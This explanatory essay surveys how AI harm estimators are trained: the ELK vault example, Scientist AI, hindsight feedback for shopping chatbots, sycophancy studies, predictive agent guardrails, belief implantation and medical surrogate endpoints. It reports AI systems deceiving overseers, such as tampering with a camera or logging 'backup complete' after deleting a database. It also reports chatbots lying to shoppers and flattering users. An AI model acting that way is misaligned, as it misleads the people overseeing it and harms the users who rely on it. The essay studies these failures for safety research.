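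If people's verdicts changed only because clear cases became rare, it is a mistake for the AI to follow them. To detect this, a developer can keep a fixed set of old items and regularly mix some into the annotators' work. If verdicts on the old items stay the same while annotators flag more of the new items, the new items are probably different. If verdicts on the old items change, the annotators' standard has changed, and the developer can ask them to judge those items again alongside some clearly harmful examples. A verdict based on new facts should stay the same after that comparison, but one caused by the rarity of clear cases may not. Albrecht and Spektor report that in a 2022 study by Levari, adding more extreme examples of the rare category reduced or eliminated the shift in judgments.

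## Can training make a model report harm and not what people would say?

Even annotators with consistent standards can't label a danger they can't see. A capable model may still represent that danger internally, because it needs the information to predict what will happen next. Getting the model to report this information is a problem researchers call eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) described it in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, written for the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group.

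### The vault and the camera

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" gives the example of an AI that protects a diamond in a vault full of machinery too complicated for people to operate. The AI contains a predictor that forecasts what the camera will show next, given the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions. People judge how good such footage looks, and the AI searches for actions whose predicted footage they would like. The footage would look perfect if the AI swapped the diamond for a fake or put a picture of it in front of the camera, so the AI may choose to do either. An agent on a company's server could cause the same problem by deleting a database and writing "backup complete" in the log that people check.

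The predictor must somehow detect the picture to forecast footage of it, so some part of its computation tracks the tampering and makes its forecasts more accurate. To extract this information, the developer adds a reporter, a second output that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?" The developer trains the reporter on people's answers, using only cases simple enough for people to be sure what happened.

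### Two reporters with the same score

Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. The direct translator looks up the fact in the predictor's calculations and puts it into human terms. For example, if the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, the translator finds the diamond and checks whether it is inside the vault. The human simulator uses only the actions and the predicted footage to work out what a person who saw them would believe.

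| What happens | Human label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody enters the vault | Diamond is there | Diamond is there | Diamond is there |
| A burglar takes the diamond in full view | Diamond is gone | Diamond is gone | Diamond is gone |
| A burglar hides the theft behind a picture | Diamond is there | Diamond is gone | Diamond is there |

People can check cases like the first two, and both reporters get them right. The reporters give different answers only when the burglar fools the people watching. A developer who wants to predict harm needs the translator, because the simulator predicts what people would judge even when the developer asks about the diamond.

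The worry that training will produce the simulator rests on three premises:

1. On every case that people label correctly, both reporters give the same answer, so the labels can't distinguish them.
2. The simulator may be simpler or quicker to compute, and training may favour it for that reason.
3. When people label a case wrongly, the simulator reproduces the mistake and the translator doesn't, so the simulator scores higher.

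These premises imply that a high score on human labels is no evidence that training produced the translator, but they don't prove that training will produce the simulator.

Imitating a person can be simpler than looking up a fact. Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules. Suppose people see only how many cells are alive in each large block and explain what they see as moving objects, while a predictor tracks every cell. To answer a question about an object, the translator needs a description of the exact pattern of cells that makes up that object, whereas the simulator needs only the rules by which people expect objects to behave. For large enough objects, the patterns take longer to describe than the rules. Similarly, the more a predictor's internal description of the world differs from ours, the harder it is to translate.

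Label errors give the simulator an advantage. Suppose people were fooled in 20 of a developer's 10,000 labelled cases. The simulator matches every label and the translator matches 99.8%, so a developer who picks the reporter that matches the most labels picks the simulator. As with label bias in general, the damage comes from mistakes that most people would make on the same case, not from random errors.

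Christiano and colleagues think developers can manage such errors by penalising only answers that a person is confident are wrong, having an AI point out how a label might be mistaken, and rechecking the few examples that most influence the result. They estimate that if the translator takes 10,000 examples to learn, the error rate must be well below 1 in 10,000. Harm labels are probably wrong much more often than that, given how often annotators miss the same dangers.

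### Better labels

One remedy is to use labels from someone who knows more than the onlookers. A person could operate the vault, tamper with the camera in one of a hundred ways, and then label the case truthfully. A reporter that simulates an ordinary onlooker would get these cases wrong, but one that simulates someone who checks for all hundred tricks would get them right, as would the translator. If AI assistants teach people to recognise more tricks, training could produce a reporter that simulates people helped by those assistants.

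Each improvement brings the simulator closer to informed judgment, but it still fails if an AI tampers with the camera by exploiting a fact about computer chips that no person understands. Simulating well-informed people would greatly improve today's harm estimators, because a specialist could explain many of the dangers that annotators miss. The remaining failures matter most for AI whose plans no one can understand.

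An engineer can also separate the two reporters by testing an agent's command on a copied machine and recording the outcome. Contestants suggested training in simulations like this, but the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* objected that realistic simulations are hard to build, and that a reporter could be honest in the simulation but not in the real world. The objection is weaker for software, because the copy can be nearly exact. But the engineer still relies on software to record the outcome. If the command damages the tool that lists files, the record will be wrong, and a model trained on such records could learn to predict the record instead of the loss.

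### Penalties on the reporter

Because the labels fit both reporters, another approach is to penalise something about how the simulator works, such as the computing time it uses. The simulator has to make every inference a person would make from the footage, whereas the translator can reuse the predictor's inferences. Christiano and colleagues answer that the inferences in the training cases may be too easy for this reuse to save much time, though they can't rule out a set of cases hard enough to make the penalty work.

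A related penalty would apply to reporters that wait for the finished footage, since the translator can answer as soon as the predictor has worked out that the diamond is gone. The penalty could fail if a burglar disables the camera before deciding whether to steal the diamond. Once the camera is disabled, it is settled that people will see nothing wrong, but not whether the diamond will be gone. A reporter under pressure to answer early would say that the diamond is safe.

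In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center received 197 proposals in a contest for solutions. It awarded $274,000, including 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, and described a counterexample to every main family of proposals:

| Proposal | Why it should favour the translator | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Reward answers that help a second AI with some task | True answers carry useful information | The reporter encodes information in answers that nobody can check, such as what is on the far side of the moon |
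| Penalise sudden changes of answer | If a burglar puts up a screen faster and faster, the simulator's answer flips once the camera misses it | A tiny internal change, such as adding the word "not", can represent a big change in the world |
| Limit how much of the predictor's state the reporter reads | The translator needs only the part about the diamond | Working out what people will believe can take less information than working out the truth |
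| Compress the predictor's state before the reporter reads it | The simulator loses the details of the footage | The compression itself can simulate a person and keep only the person's conclusions |
| Edit the predictor's state to change one answer, then check the others | Related answers should change sensibly | The reporter detects the edit and describes what a person would expect to follow from it |
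| Train reporters for a series of gradually stronger predictors | An honest reporter should need only small updates | The predictor starts to use a new method, for which it is easier to add a simulator |

The researchers reject a proposal if they can describe any coherent case in which it fails, however unlikely. They chose this standard because a method that works on today's AI could stop working soon after AI outsmarts people. The counterexamples therefore show that these proposals could fail, but not that they usually would, and nobody tested them on real models for the contest. Christiano thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that a solution for the worst case exists.

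For a developer who can't wait for such a solution, Christiano and colleagues suggest training many reporters with different penalties and data, and treating an action as suspect if any of them reports tampering. One reporter out of fifty reporting that the diamond is gone would be enough, because the other forty-nine may be simulating a person who was fooled, but this rule also produces more false alarms.

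### How the Scientist AI treats facts and statements

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) try to avoid the problem by changing what the model learns from. Their proposed model, Scientist AI, estimates the probability that a statement in ordinary language is true. It has no separate reporter because the predictor itself answers questions about the world.

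Before training, a data pipeline turns every source into one of two kinds of record:

- A factual record is a direct measurement, the output of a computation that someone has run, or a proven statement.
- A communication act records who said or wrote something, where and when.

*The Case for Scientist AI*, by LawZero, the research organisation developing the design, gives the average temperature in Zagreb in 2024 as an example of a fact. Most text, though, goes into the second category. If someone writes "Red is the best color", the pipeline records only that this person wrote it. The record is true even if the claim is false. For example, the Flat Earth Society did publish the claim that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward.

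A model trained only on these records could still learn nothing except what people tend to say. So the design adds an unobserved variable. Whenever a record shows that someone asserted x, training must consider "x is true" as part of the explanation. The chance of the record is then

P(A wrote x) = P(A wrote x | x is true) × P(x is true) + P(A wrote x | x is false) × P(x is false)

During training, the predictor estimates how likely x is to be true and how people behave when it is true and when it is false. A second component, the Explainer, proposes other unobserved statements that could help, such as "A copied this from B". After training, a user can ask whether x is true instead of who would say it. The design also rules out training the predictor on the effects of its own answers.

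### One harm query in two forms

Suppose a medical chatbot is about to tell a user that two medicines are safe to take together. A risk estimator built this way could answer either of these queries:

- "A clinician who reviews this reply will write that it is harmful."
- "A user who takes both medicines for a month will suffer liver damage."

Ten health websites describe the combination as safe, and the clinicians rely on them. If 5% of clinicians would still object, the correct answer to the first query is 5%, regardless of how the medicines affect the liver.

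The second query requires a guess about why the websites agree. Suppose that 20% of similar combinations are toxic, and that a toxic combination always damages the liver within a month. A website that does its own research calls a safe combination safe 90% of the time, and a toxic one safe 30% of the time. Each independent "safe" therefore divides the odds of toxicity by three. If nine of the websites copied the tenth, all ten together count as only one piece of evidence. There may also be a laboratory result that is 20 times as likely if the combination is toxic. The probability of liver damage is then:

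| Why the websites agree | Without the laboratory result | With the laboratory result |
|---|---|---|
| Each did its own research | Less than 0.001% | 0.01% |
| Nine copied the tenth | 8% | 63% |
| Either is equally likely beforehand | 6% | 55% |

A predictor that doesn't allow for copying assigns a probability close to 100% to the combination being safe, and the laboratory result barely changes that. A predictor that allows for copying raises its estimate of liver damage to 55% after the laboratory result. Its probability that the websites copied one another also rises, from 74% to 87%, because all ten websites are more likely to be wrong together if they copied.

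Without the laboratory result, the predictor's answer is 6%, almost the same as the share of clinicians who would object. Asking about the fact instead of the opinion makes a large difference only when the predictor has some evidence besides people's statements. That evidence could be a test of these two medicines, but general knowledge of how the liver breaks down drugs could also be enough.

### Whether truth explains what people say

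Bengio and colleagues assume, for three reasons, that facts will be central to the best explanations of people's statements. People's beliefs usually have causes in the world. One fact can explain statements by many people in many settings. And facts have to be consistent with one another, whereas people can contradict each other.

Shared errors are a problem for this assumption, but the medicine example suggests that the predictor can recover from one if it considers the right explanation and has some evidence that conflicts with the error. The Explainer can propose facts about the sources too, such as that nine websites copied the tenth. If a false belief is universal and no measurement contradicts it, the predictor will probably share it.

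A more serious objection is that "x is true" is only the name of a variable. Training might make the variable mean something else, such as "well-informed people accept x", which also explains why people write x. The model would then still be a human simulator, and a user who asked about liver damage would get a forecast of expert opinion.

Bengio and colleagues reply that the wrong meaning would have to fit every paraphrase, translation, contradiction and measurement related to x. They expect this to make the wrong meaning more complicated than the right one, so training should avoid it. Christiano and colleagues argue, however, that the right answer can be the more complicated one when a model's internal description of the world is very different from ours. The Scientist AI has an advantage because it has to express its explanations in ordinary sentences. But a neural network still computes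 the probabilities, and its internal calculations may be as foreign to us as those of the vault's predictor.

The most useful training examples would be measurements that contradict what experts believed at the time, because they would penalise a variable that meant "experts accept x". But like better labels for the vault, they couldn't rule out a variable that meant "people who had seen all these measurements would accept x". That variable would differ from the truth only in cases that even those people would get wrong.

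### Fields with few verified facts

Chemistry has many measurements, but much of what people write about harm isn't based on any. The predictor might learn to treat "x is true" correctly in chemistry, but treat it as "people say x" in a field where its training data is mostly opinions.

Bengio and colleagues reply that the model gets training on truth variables in every field, because every assertion comes with one. They also expect the meaning of factual sentences to carry over to new subjects, since language builds new sentences from familiar parts. They say both premises still need testing, and their paper reports no experiments, but it does propose some tests. A developer could present the same claim as a fact and as something someone said, check whether answers survive paraphrase and translation, and look closely at subjects where the training data contain mostly opinions.

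The paper also lists what the pipeline must achieve without giving a complete algorithm, and a mistake in the pipeline could undo the rest of the design. For example, "the camera showed a diamond at nine o'clock" is true even if someone had put a picture in front of the lens. If the pipeline instead records "the diamond was in the vault at nine o'clock" as a measurement, it treats the deception as a verified fact. Likewise, an arrest record is a fact about what the police did. If the pipeline records it as a fact about who committed a crime, the predictor inherits the label bias in arrest data.

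Some questions about harm may have no factual answer. Bengio and colleagues take no position on whether moral claims can be true. Their pipeline records "torture is wrong" as something a person said, and their accuracy argument covers only claims with a definite truth value. So a developer who uses the Scientist AI, like the developer of any outcome estimator, must first define harm as an event.

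### What the accuracy argument establishes

Bengio and colleagues require the predictor's training objective to have only one perfect solution, the Bayesian posterior, which is the probability of each statement given some starting assumptions and all the data. They then assume that with enough computing power the predictor gets close to this posterior on nearly all of users' queries. From this they prove that the predictor will rarely be nearly certain of something that isn't nearly certain under the posterior.

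The proof takes only a few lines and relies mostly on its assumption. If the predictor gives an action less than a 5% chance of harm when the posterior gives it more than 10%, the two differ by more than five percentage points, and gaps of that size are assumed to become rare. Rare mistakes could still matter disproportionately if an agent keeps proposing actions until one gets a low score. The paper does not cover deliberately misleading queries.

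A model that matches the posterior perfectly can still be wrong. In the medicine example, the correct posterior without the laboratory result is 6%, even if the combination is in fact toxic. Bengio and colleagues accept this. They call an answer honest if it reflects the evidence and isn't chosen for its effects, so an honest predictor can be wrong. Whether the data are good enough to recognise a given hazard is, for them, a separate question.

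They also say that their design only partly mitigates the ELK problem. It helps with information that a model can put into words, because users can ask about it directly and inspect the statements behind an answer. Those statements must also contribute to the prediction, so training should penalise a plausible explanation that doesn't support its conclusion. But the network might hold information that appears in no statement, or contain a hidden process that gives sensible explanations while distorting the answers that matter for safety. They argue separately that training is very unlikely to produce distortions coordinated enough to cause serious harm, but this doesn't show that the model reports all the information it holds.

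### Evidence from existing language models

Some recent experiments examine whether ordinary language models, which don't have the Scientist AI's training, keep truth separate from what people say.

Asking a model directly often works well. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) compared a model's stated probability for an event with a belief inferred from many of its responses. For the best models, the stated probability achieved over 90% of the inferred belief's predictive performance. Weaker models did much worse. This is encouraging for asking models about harm, but it doesn't show what would happen on questions where people are mistaken and training rewarded the model for agreeing with them.

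Models can also err in the opposite direction from the human simulator. *Scientists just uncovered a major limitation in how AI models understand truth* (Dolan, 2025) reports a study in which even advanced models often failed to acknowledge that a person could hold a false belief. A model with this fault would predict annotators' verdicts poorly when the annotators are wrong.

Other researchers use truth probes, which are simple classifiers trained to distinguish true statements from false ones by a model's internal activity. *Split Personality Training* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment by Mallen and Belrose in which probes recovered correct answers from models whose outputs were wrong. This is close to what a direct translator would do, and it shows that a model can at least contain the correct answer when its output is wrong.

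In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested whether a model's internal representation of what is true changes when it plays someone with false beliefs. They had Llama 3.3 70B, an older open-weight model, play 15 characters from the past. They compared falsehoods the character would have believed, such as the claim that light travels through an "aether", with falsehoods the character would have rejected. The table shows what happened to the believed falsehoods after three kinds of training. The scores come from a probe of the model's internal representation, on a scale where a typical false statement scores 0 and a typical true one scores 1. In the last row, the training made the model broadly malicious instead of giving it a character, and the falsehoods were about historical atrocities.

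| Training | Rise in the probe's score | How often the model defended false claims when challenged |
|---|---|---|
| Examples of the character's answers | 0.05 | 14% |
| Deeper training in the character's outlook | 0.12 | 62% |
| Training that made the model malicious | 0.28 | 56% |

After the lightest training, the model answered convincingly as the character, but its internal representation of the truth hardly changed. This suggests that a model can predict what someone would say while still representing what is true. The separation wasn't complete, because role-play raised the probe's scores for falsehoods the character would have believed relative to those the character would have rejected. Sturgeon and colleagues also warn that their probes may detect how coherent or likely a statement is rather than whether the model treats it as true.

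*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that existing probing methods often rest on flawed assumptions. A model may have no information about a statement, in which case neither "true" nor "false" describes its internal state. A probe that must choose between them could label an unfamiliar danger as safe.

Even a reliable probe can't correct an error that the model has learned as fact. *Believe It or Not* (2025) reports experiments that implanted false facts in language models, either through the prompt or by training on synthetic documents. Standard truth probes then scored the implanted facts much like genuine knowledge, and the original true facts as false. According to Sturgeon and colleagues, earlier work found that implanted beliefs were fragile when they contradicted basic knowledge of the world. A false claim that two medicines are safe together doesn't contradict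 such basic knowledge, so if enough training documents repeat it, a direct translator could accurately report what the model has learned and still tell the user that the combination is safe.

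## Harms that appear only later

A harm label is often a guess about the future. A clinician who calls a combination of medicines safe is predicting that patients' livers will still be healthy in a month. An annotator who approves an agent's command is predicting that nothing will break after it runs. An estimator trained on such labels learns to predict what people expect to happen.

An outcome target replaces the guess with a record, but the developer has to decide how long to wait before closing the record. The target becomes

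P(H within time T | do(a), x)

Suppose an agent saves a password in an unencrypted file, and each day there is a 0.03% chance that somebody steals it. The chance of theft is about 0.9% within a month and about 10% within a year. An operator who blocks any action with more than a 2% chance of harm would allow this one if the AI forecasts harm within a month and block it if the AI forecasts harm within a year, though both forecasts are correct.

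A longer horizon catches more harm, but the developer has to wait a year for each label, and by then the agents, tools and attackers may have changed. It also includes more bad outcomes with unrelated causes, since most disks eventually fail and every patient eventually dies. Over long horizons, the change in risk compared with a baseline is therefore more informative than the overall probability of a bad outcome.

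### Foresight and hindsight

Many developers train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which adjusts a model to produce replies that people rate highly. People usually give these ratings right after a conversation. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue that such ratings depend on what the user expects to happen next, and that the chatbot's words can change those expectations.

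They define two quantities. Let s be the true state of the world when the conversation ends, such as whether a television has the resolution that a shopper wants. Let U(s) be how well things go for the user from then on, given what the user does after the conversation. Then:

- The foresight value is the average of U(s) over the user's beliefs about s.
- The hindsight value is the average of U(s) over a world model's beliefs about s.

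A world model is an AI that predicts what will happen. The developer can keep the conversation out of the model's input, so nothing the chatbot says can change the model's predictions about the television.

Suppose a chatbot leaves a shopper 90% sure that a television has 8K resolution, and the shopper buys it. The purchase is worth 1 if the television has 8K and −1 if it doesn't. The foresight value is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If the chance of 8K is 10% according to the world model, the hindsight value is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8. A more convincing lie would raise the foresight value but leave the hindsight value unchanged.

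### Chatbots that advised shoppers

Liang and colleagues tested the difference by training chatbots to advise simulated shoppers. Each shopper needed a particular feature and could choose one of three products or buy nothing. The chatbot could see every product's features, but the shopper had to ask about them. A larger language model played the shoppers and compared 10,000 pairs of conversations to produce the training data. In one version, the larger model judged the chatbot as soon as the shopper had decided. In the other, it first learned how the decision turned out.

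The researchers scored each shopper's result on a utility scale:

- Buying nothing scores 0.
- Buying a product without the required feature scores −1.
- Buying a suitable product scores the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. Paying $1,250 when another suitable product cost $1,000 scores 0.8.

They also rescaled satisfaction ratings to run from −1 to 1. For the chatbot Llama-2-7B, trained by a standard method called PPO, the averages were:

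| When the judge gave feedback | Satisfaction | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| At once | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After an outcome simulated by a larger model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| After an outcome simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

With immediate feedback, satisfaction rose during training while utility fell. An average utility of −0.71 means that at least 71% of shoppers bought something that lacked what they needed, because only an unsuitable purchase scores below 0 and no result scores below −1. In one conversation, this chatbot claimed that two of the three televisions had 8K resolution, when none did. The chatbot trained with hindsight correctly said that none did.

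The last row suggests that the simulator doesn't have to be very accurate. Liang and colleagues explain that its mistakes don't depend on what the chatbot told the shopper, so the chatbot gains nothing by misleading anyone.

They then had 200 people shop with one of two chatbots, both based on Llama-3-8B. Participants rated the chatbot from 1 to 5 after deciding what to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement, and everyone gave a second rating. Finally, buyers chose whether to keep or return the product, and the researchers counted returns as regret.

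| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| First rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |

People's first ratings of the two chatbots were almost identical, so an estimator that predicted those ratings perfectly would have shown almost no difference between them. The ratings diverged only after people learned what they had bought.

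The delay in this experiment was artificial, because the answer was in a table all along. The experiment shows that people judge advice better once they know its result, but not that a simulator can predict results that take months to appear. Liang and colleagues say that long chains of cause and effect will need more elaborate simulations. People who bought nothing received no further information, so their second ratings couldn't reflect a good product they had missed. A rating given in hindsight is closer to informed judgment than the first rating was, but it is still a human judgment and not a record of harm.

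The paper also calculates how much a simulation can miss by stopping early. Suppose each step into the future counts γ times as much as the step before, where γ is a discount factor below 1, and R is the gap between the best and worst possible results of a single step. If the simulation stops after N steps, its estimate of the difference between two chatbots' utilities is wrong by at most

γ^(N+1) × R ÷ (1 − γ)

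With one step per day and γ = 0.99, the largest possible difference is 100R. Stopping after 30 days could cause an error of 73R, and stopping after a year could cause one of 2.5R. But the error shrinks only because the formula gives later harms less weight. A death a year from now gets about a fortieth of the weight of a death today, so a developer who considers the two equally bad can't rely on this bound.

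### Flattering advice

Similar problems may arise with sycophantic AI, which tells users what they want to hear. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI that either affirmed their behaviour or disapproved of it. In the other two, people imagined themselves in a conflict where online commenters had judged them to be in the wrong.

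Across the experiments, people rated the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. They were also 25% more convinced that they were right after the real conversations, and 43% to 62% more convinced in the imagined conflicts. They were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship after the real conversations, and 21% to 28% less willing in the imagined conflicts.

Cheng and colleagues measured these attitudes right after the exchange, so they don't know whether any friendship suffered. The comparison AI also criticized the user, so some of the difference may come from that criticism instead of the other AI's flattery.

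Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, followed people for longer and included a neutral AI for comparison. They assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic AI, a neutral one, one that challenged them, or no AI. Those with an AI discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks. The sycophantic group found their conversations more helpful than the neutral group did and felt better afterwards. But they were less satisfied with their interactions with real people, averaging 5.51 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.70 for the neutral group.

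That difference is small, and the researchers had preregistered the measure as exploratory. The sycophantic group spent as much time with other people as the neutral group did and showed no loss of intellectual humility. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, those who had one conversation with a sycophantic AI blamed the other person in a conflict no more than those who talked with a neutral AI. So the evidence for later harm is weaker than the evidence that people like the advice.

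Still, a developer could not have detected this harm from ratings of each conversation. Users felt more understood by the sycophantic AI as the weeks went on. Ibrahim and colleagues found that this helps to explain the lower satisfaction, because the AI came close to making people feel as understood as their friends and family did. When 500 other people tried all three styles of AI without labels, 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. An annotator who read one of its replies might also find nothing harmful in it, since any harm builds up over many conversations.

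### Guardrails that simulate consequences

Some guardrails for agents predict, before an action runs, whether it will cause harm later. *SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent setting up a programming project that changes the computer's main version of Python to make the code run. The change looks like a harmless upgrade, but other services on the computer depend on the old version. Repairing the damage may require reinstalling the whole system.

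SafePred uses a language model as its world model. For each proposed action, the guardrail works as follows:

1. The world model receives the action, the state of the screen, the user's task, the agent's recent steps and plan, and a list of safety policies.
2. It describes the immediate effect on the screen and the likely long-term effect, such as an obstacle that nobody can undo.
3. It lists the policies that these effects would violate, and a fixed rule turns the list into a risk score.
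4. If the score is too high, the agent receives an explanation, revises its plan and proposes something else.

The world model doesn't simulate every step between now and the later harm. Chen and colleagues consider long simulations unreliable, because an attacker or a change in the environment can intervene at any point.

On OS-Harm, a test of agents that operate a computer, the SafePred guardrail raised the share of tasks in which the agent broke no policy, whether or not it finished, from 87% to 99%. Most of that improvement came from immediate risks. On tasks with long-term risks, compliance rose from 93.2% to 100%. These percentages are consistent with a set of 44 tasks, in which case the improvement would be three tasks. A simple safety prompt also achieved 100%, so SafePred's main advantage on long-term risks was that the agent completed more of the tasks, 35% compared with 2.3% under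 the prompt.

*DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the language model with a small neural network that keeps a running summary of everything the agent has done. When the agent proposes an action, the network predicts the next summary and calculates two scores from it, one for immediate danger and one for danger that builds up over several steps. If either the immediate score or a combination of the two is too high, the guardrail stops the action.

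To train the second score, the researchers find the first hazardous step in a recorded run and give earlier steps a label that fades with distance. A step that comes d steps before the hazard gets the label

exp(−(d − 1) ÷ ρ)

where ρ controls how fast the label fades, and steps too far back get 0. Suppose an agent finds an internal file, moves it to a shared workspace and then creates a public link to it. If ρ is 2, the link and the move both get a label of 1, and finding the file gets 0.61. Finding a file does no damage, so its label comes entirely from what the agent did later in that run. The score is therefore a forecast of how agents tend to continue, and it could be wrong for an agent with different habits.

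DreamGuard intervened before the first hazardous action in 96.3% of unsafe runs on SafetyDrift, the benchmark that supplied its training data, but in 34.8% on ASSE-Security, which it had not trained on. DreamGuard takes about 25 milliseconds per check. In the same comparison, SafePred took more than seven seconds, caught 37% of unsafe runs on SafetyDrift and raised false alarms on 44% of safe ones. Lin and colleagues measured SafePred's alarms, while Chen and colleagues measured the behaviour of an agent that received its advice, so their results don't directly conflict. But they show that a guardrail's success on one benchmark is weak evidence that it will succeed on another.

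### A test of predictive guardrails

In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined whether such predictions are why agents behave more safely. They ran four language models as agents on digital office tasks and simulated household tasks. They tested each agent in three setups: without predictions, with a world model it could choose to consult, and with a guardrail that checked its actions and could block them. The table shows scores out of 100 for the digital tasks.

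| Agent | Safety, no prediction | Safety, optional | Safety, mandatory | Completion, no prediction | Completion, mandatory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 85.2 |

Mandatory checks improved every agent's safety score in the digital tasks, although two agents completed noticeably less work. In the household tasks, the checks raised the share of tasks completed safely from 20% to 33% for Gemini but lowered it for the other three agents. With the checks, agents used 6.3 times as many tokens (the units of text that a language model processes) in digital tasks and 3.2 times as many in household tasks.

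The world model's predictions did little to make agents safer when consulting it was optional. Agents consulted it in 25% to 47% of digital tasks and usually changed their action afterwards, but they replaced an unsafe action with a safe one in at most 20% of the recorded cases. In one run, an agent took a forecast of zero risk as confirmation and published a document without checking further.

Zhao and colleagues gave seven models the start of a recorded run and asked whether a particular later action would be risky. For several models, the share of risky actions they identified fell sharply beyond the next action, but their overall accuracy did not, because most actions were harmless. The decline wasn't steady for every model. The task also gets harder in two ways, because five actions ahead, a model has to predict both what the agent will do and whether it will be dangerous.

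The researchers then tampered with the guardrail's predictions before the Qwen agent received them. They also replaced the predictions with the results of running the actions in a separate copy of the environment.

| Information given to the guardrail and agent | Safety | Completion |
|---|---|---|
| No prediction | 76.8 | 83.6 |
| Normal prediction | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Explanation replaced with irrelevant text | 88.6 | 71.9 |
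| Prediction reversed | 90.1 | 13.7 |
| Result of a trial run in a copy | 84.7 | 78.3 |

Most of the tampering changed only the explanation, so the guardrail still had the original verdict on whether the action was risky and could still block it. The safety gain with irrelevant text therefore shows that the agent didn't need the explanation to be safer, not that the content of the predictions made no difference. The agent did need the explanation to finish its work, because an agent that doesn't know why its action failed can't easily fix it.

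Only the reversed predictions changed the verdict. The guardrail then blocked actions the world model predicted were safe and allowed those it predicted were dangerous. The agent completed very little, so it had few chances to break rules. A high safety score is therefore hard to interpret without the completion score.

The trial runs are the closest thing in this experiment to an outcome record, but they did no better than ordinary predictions. A trial run shows only the immediate effect of one action, so it can't show what the agent will do three steps later, and violations continued to occur at those later steps.

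"Risk" in all of these results means breaking a benchmark's rules. In the digital tasks, the rules cover which tools an agent may use, which files it may open and where information may go. Publishing a report that contains people's names breaks such a rule whether or not anyone reads the report. SafePred likewise scores predicted policy violations, with a language model judging compliance, and human reviewers checked DreamGuard's hazard labels. These guardrails predict consequences, but they are trained or tested against a person's or model's judgment of which consequences are bad, and none of the tests tracked whether an action later hurt anyone.

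### Early stand-ins for late outcomes

A developer who can't wait for the real outcome can predict an early sign of it instead. Medical researchers call such a sign a surrogate endpoint. They may measure blood pressure, for example, instead of waiting years to count strokes. But a treatment can improve a surrogate while making patients worse off.

The best-known case is the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST). After a heart attack, people with frequent irregular heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppress those beats, so doctors expected them to save lives. Researchers enrolled patients whose irregular beats the drugs could suppress, then randomly assigned them to a drug or a placebo. After an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs (8.3%) had died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5%), according to NEJM Journal Watch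 (1991). The researchers stopped testing these two drugs early.

An estimator trained to predict irregular heartbeats would have predicted them correctly and rated the drugs safe. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* calls this pattern the surrogate paradox, in which a treatment improves a surrogate (here, heart rhythm) that is associated with better outcomes, but makes the outcome worse.

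In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice stated the condition that rules this out. *Informed decision‐making* gives it in terms of death rates over time. In simpler notation, let S be the early sign, H the later harm and a the action. S must help to predict H, and it must also satisfy

P(H | S, a) = P(H | S)

Given the early sign, the chance of harm must be the same whichever action produced that sign. The sign then captures the action's whole effect on the harm.

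CAST fails this test. Suppose that 2% of similar patients die if they have few irregular beats without taking any drug. If the condition held, about 2% of patients whose irregular beats the drugs had suppressed would also die. In fact, about 8% of patients on the drugs died, so the drugs must have affected survival in some way that the heartbeats didn't show.

*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* describes three ways for a surrogate to mislead, which the statistician Tyler VanderWeele identified. All three could affect a harm estimator:

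- **The action causes harm by another route.** A drug may calm the heartbeat and damage the heart in some other way. A chatbot may cut the number of complaints by flattering users while giving them worse advice.
- **The sign and the harm share a cause.** A badly scarred heart may produce both irregular beats and sudden death, in which case suppressing the beats doesn't remove the danger. Error messages may warn of a failing disk, but hiding the messages won't save the data.
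- **The action helps the wrong cases.** A drug may suppress irregular beats mainly in patients whose beats were harmless.

The shopping experiment fits the first of these descriptions. The two chatbots received nearly the same immediate ratings, but average user utility was −0.16 with one and 0.43 with the other. Predicting how well a user had done therefore required knowing which chatbot had given the advice, as well as the rating.

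Prentice's condition is hard to meet. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* considers it probably unrealistic, and *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* calls it conceptually important but of limited practical use. To check it directly, researchers need the late outcomes they had hoped not to wait for. Even then, the check applies only to the actions and people they studied. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors have wrongly extended the results of CAST to patients with quite different heart conditions, so evidence that a treatment is dangerous may also not apply to other patients.

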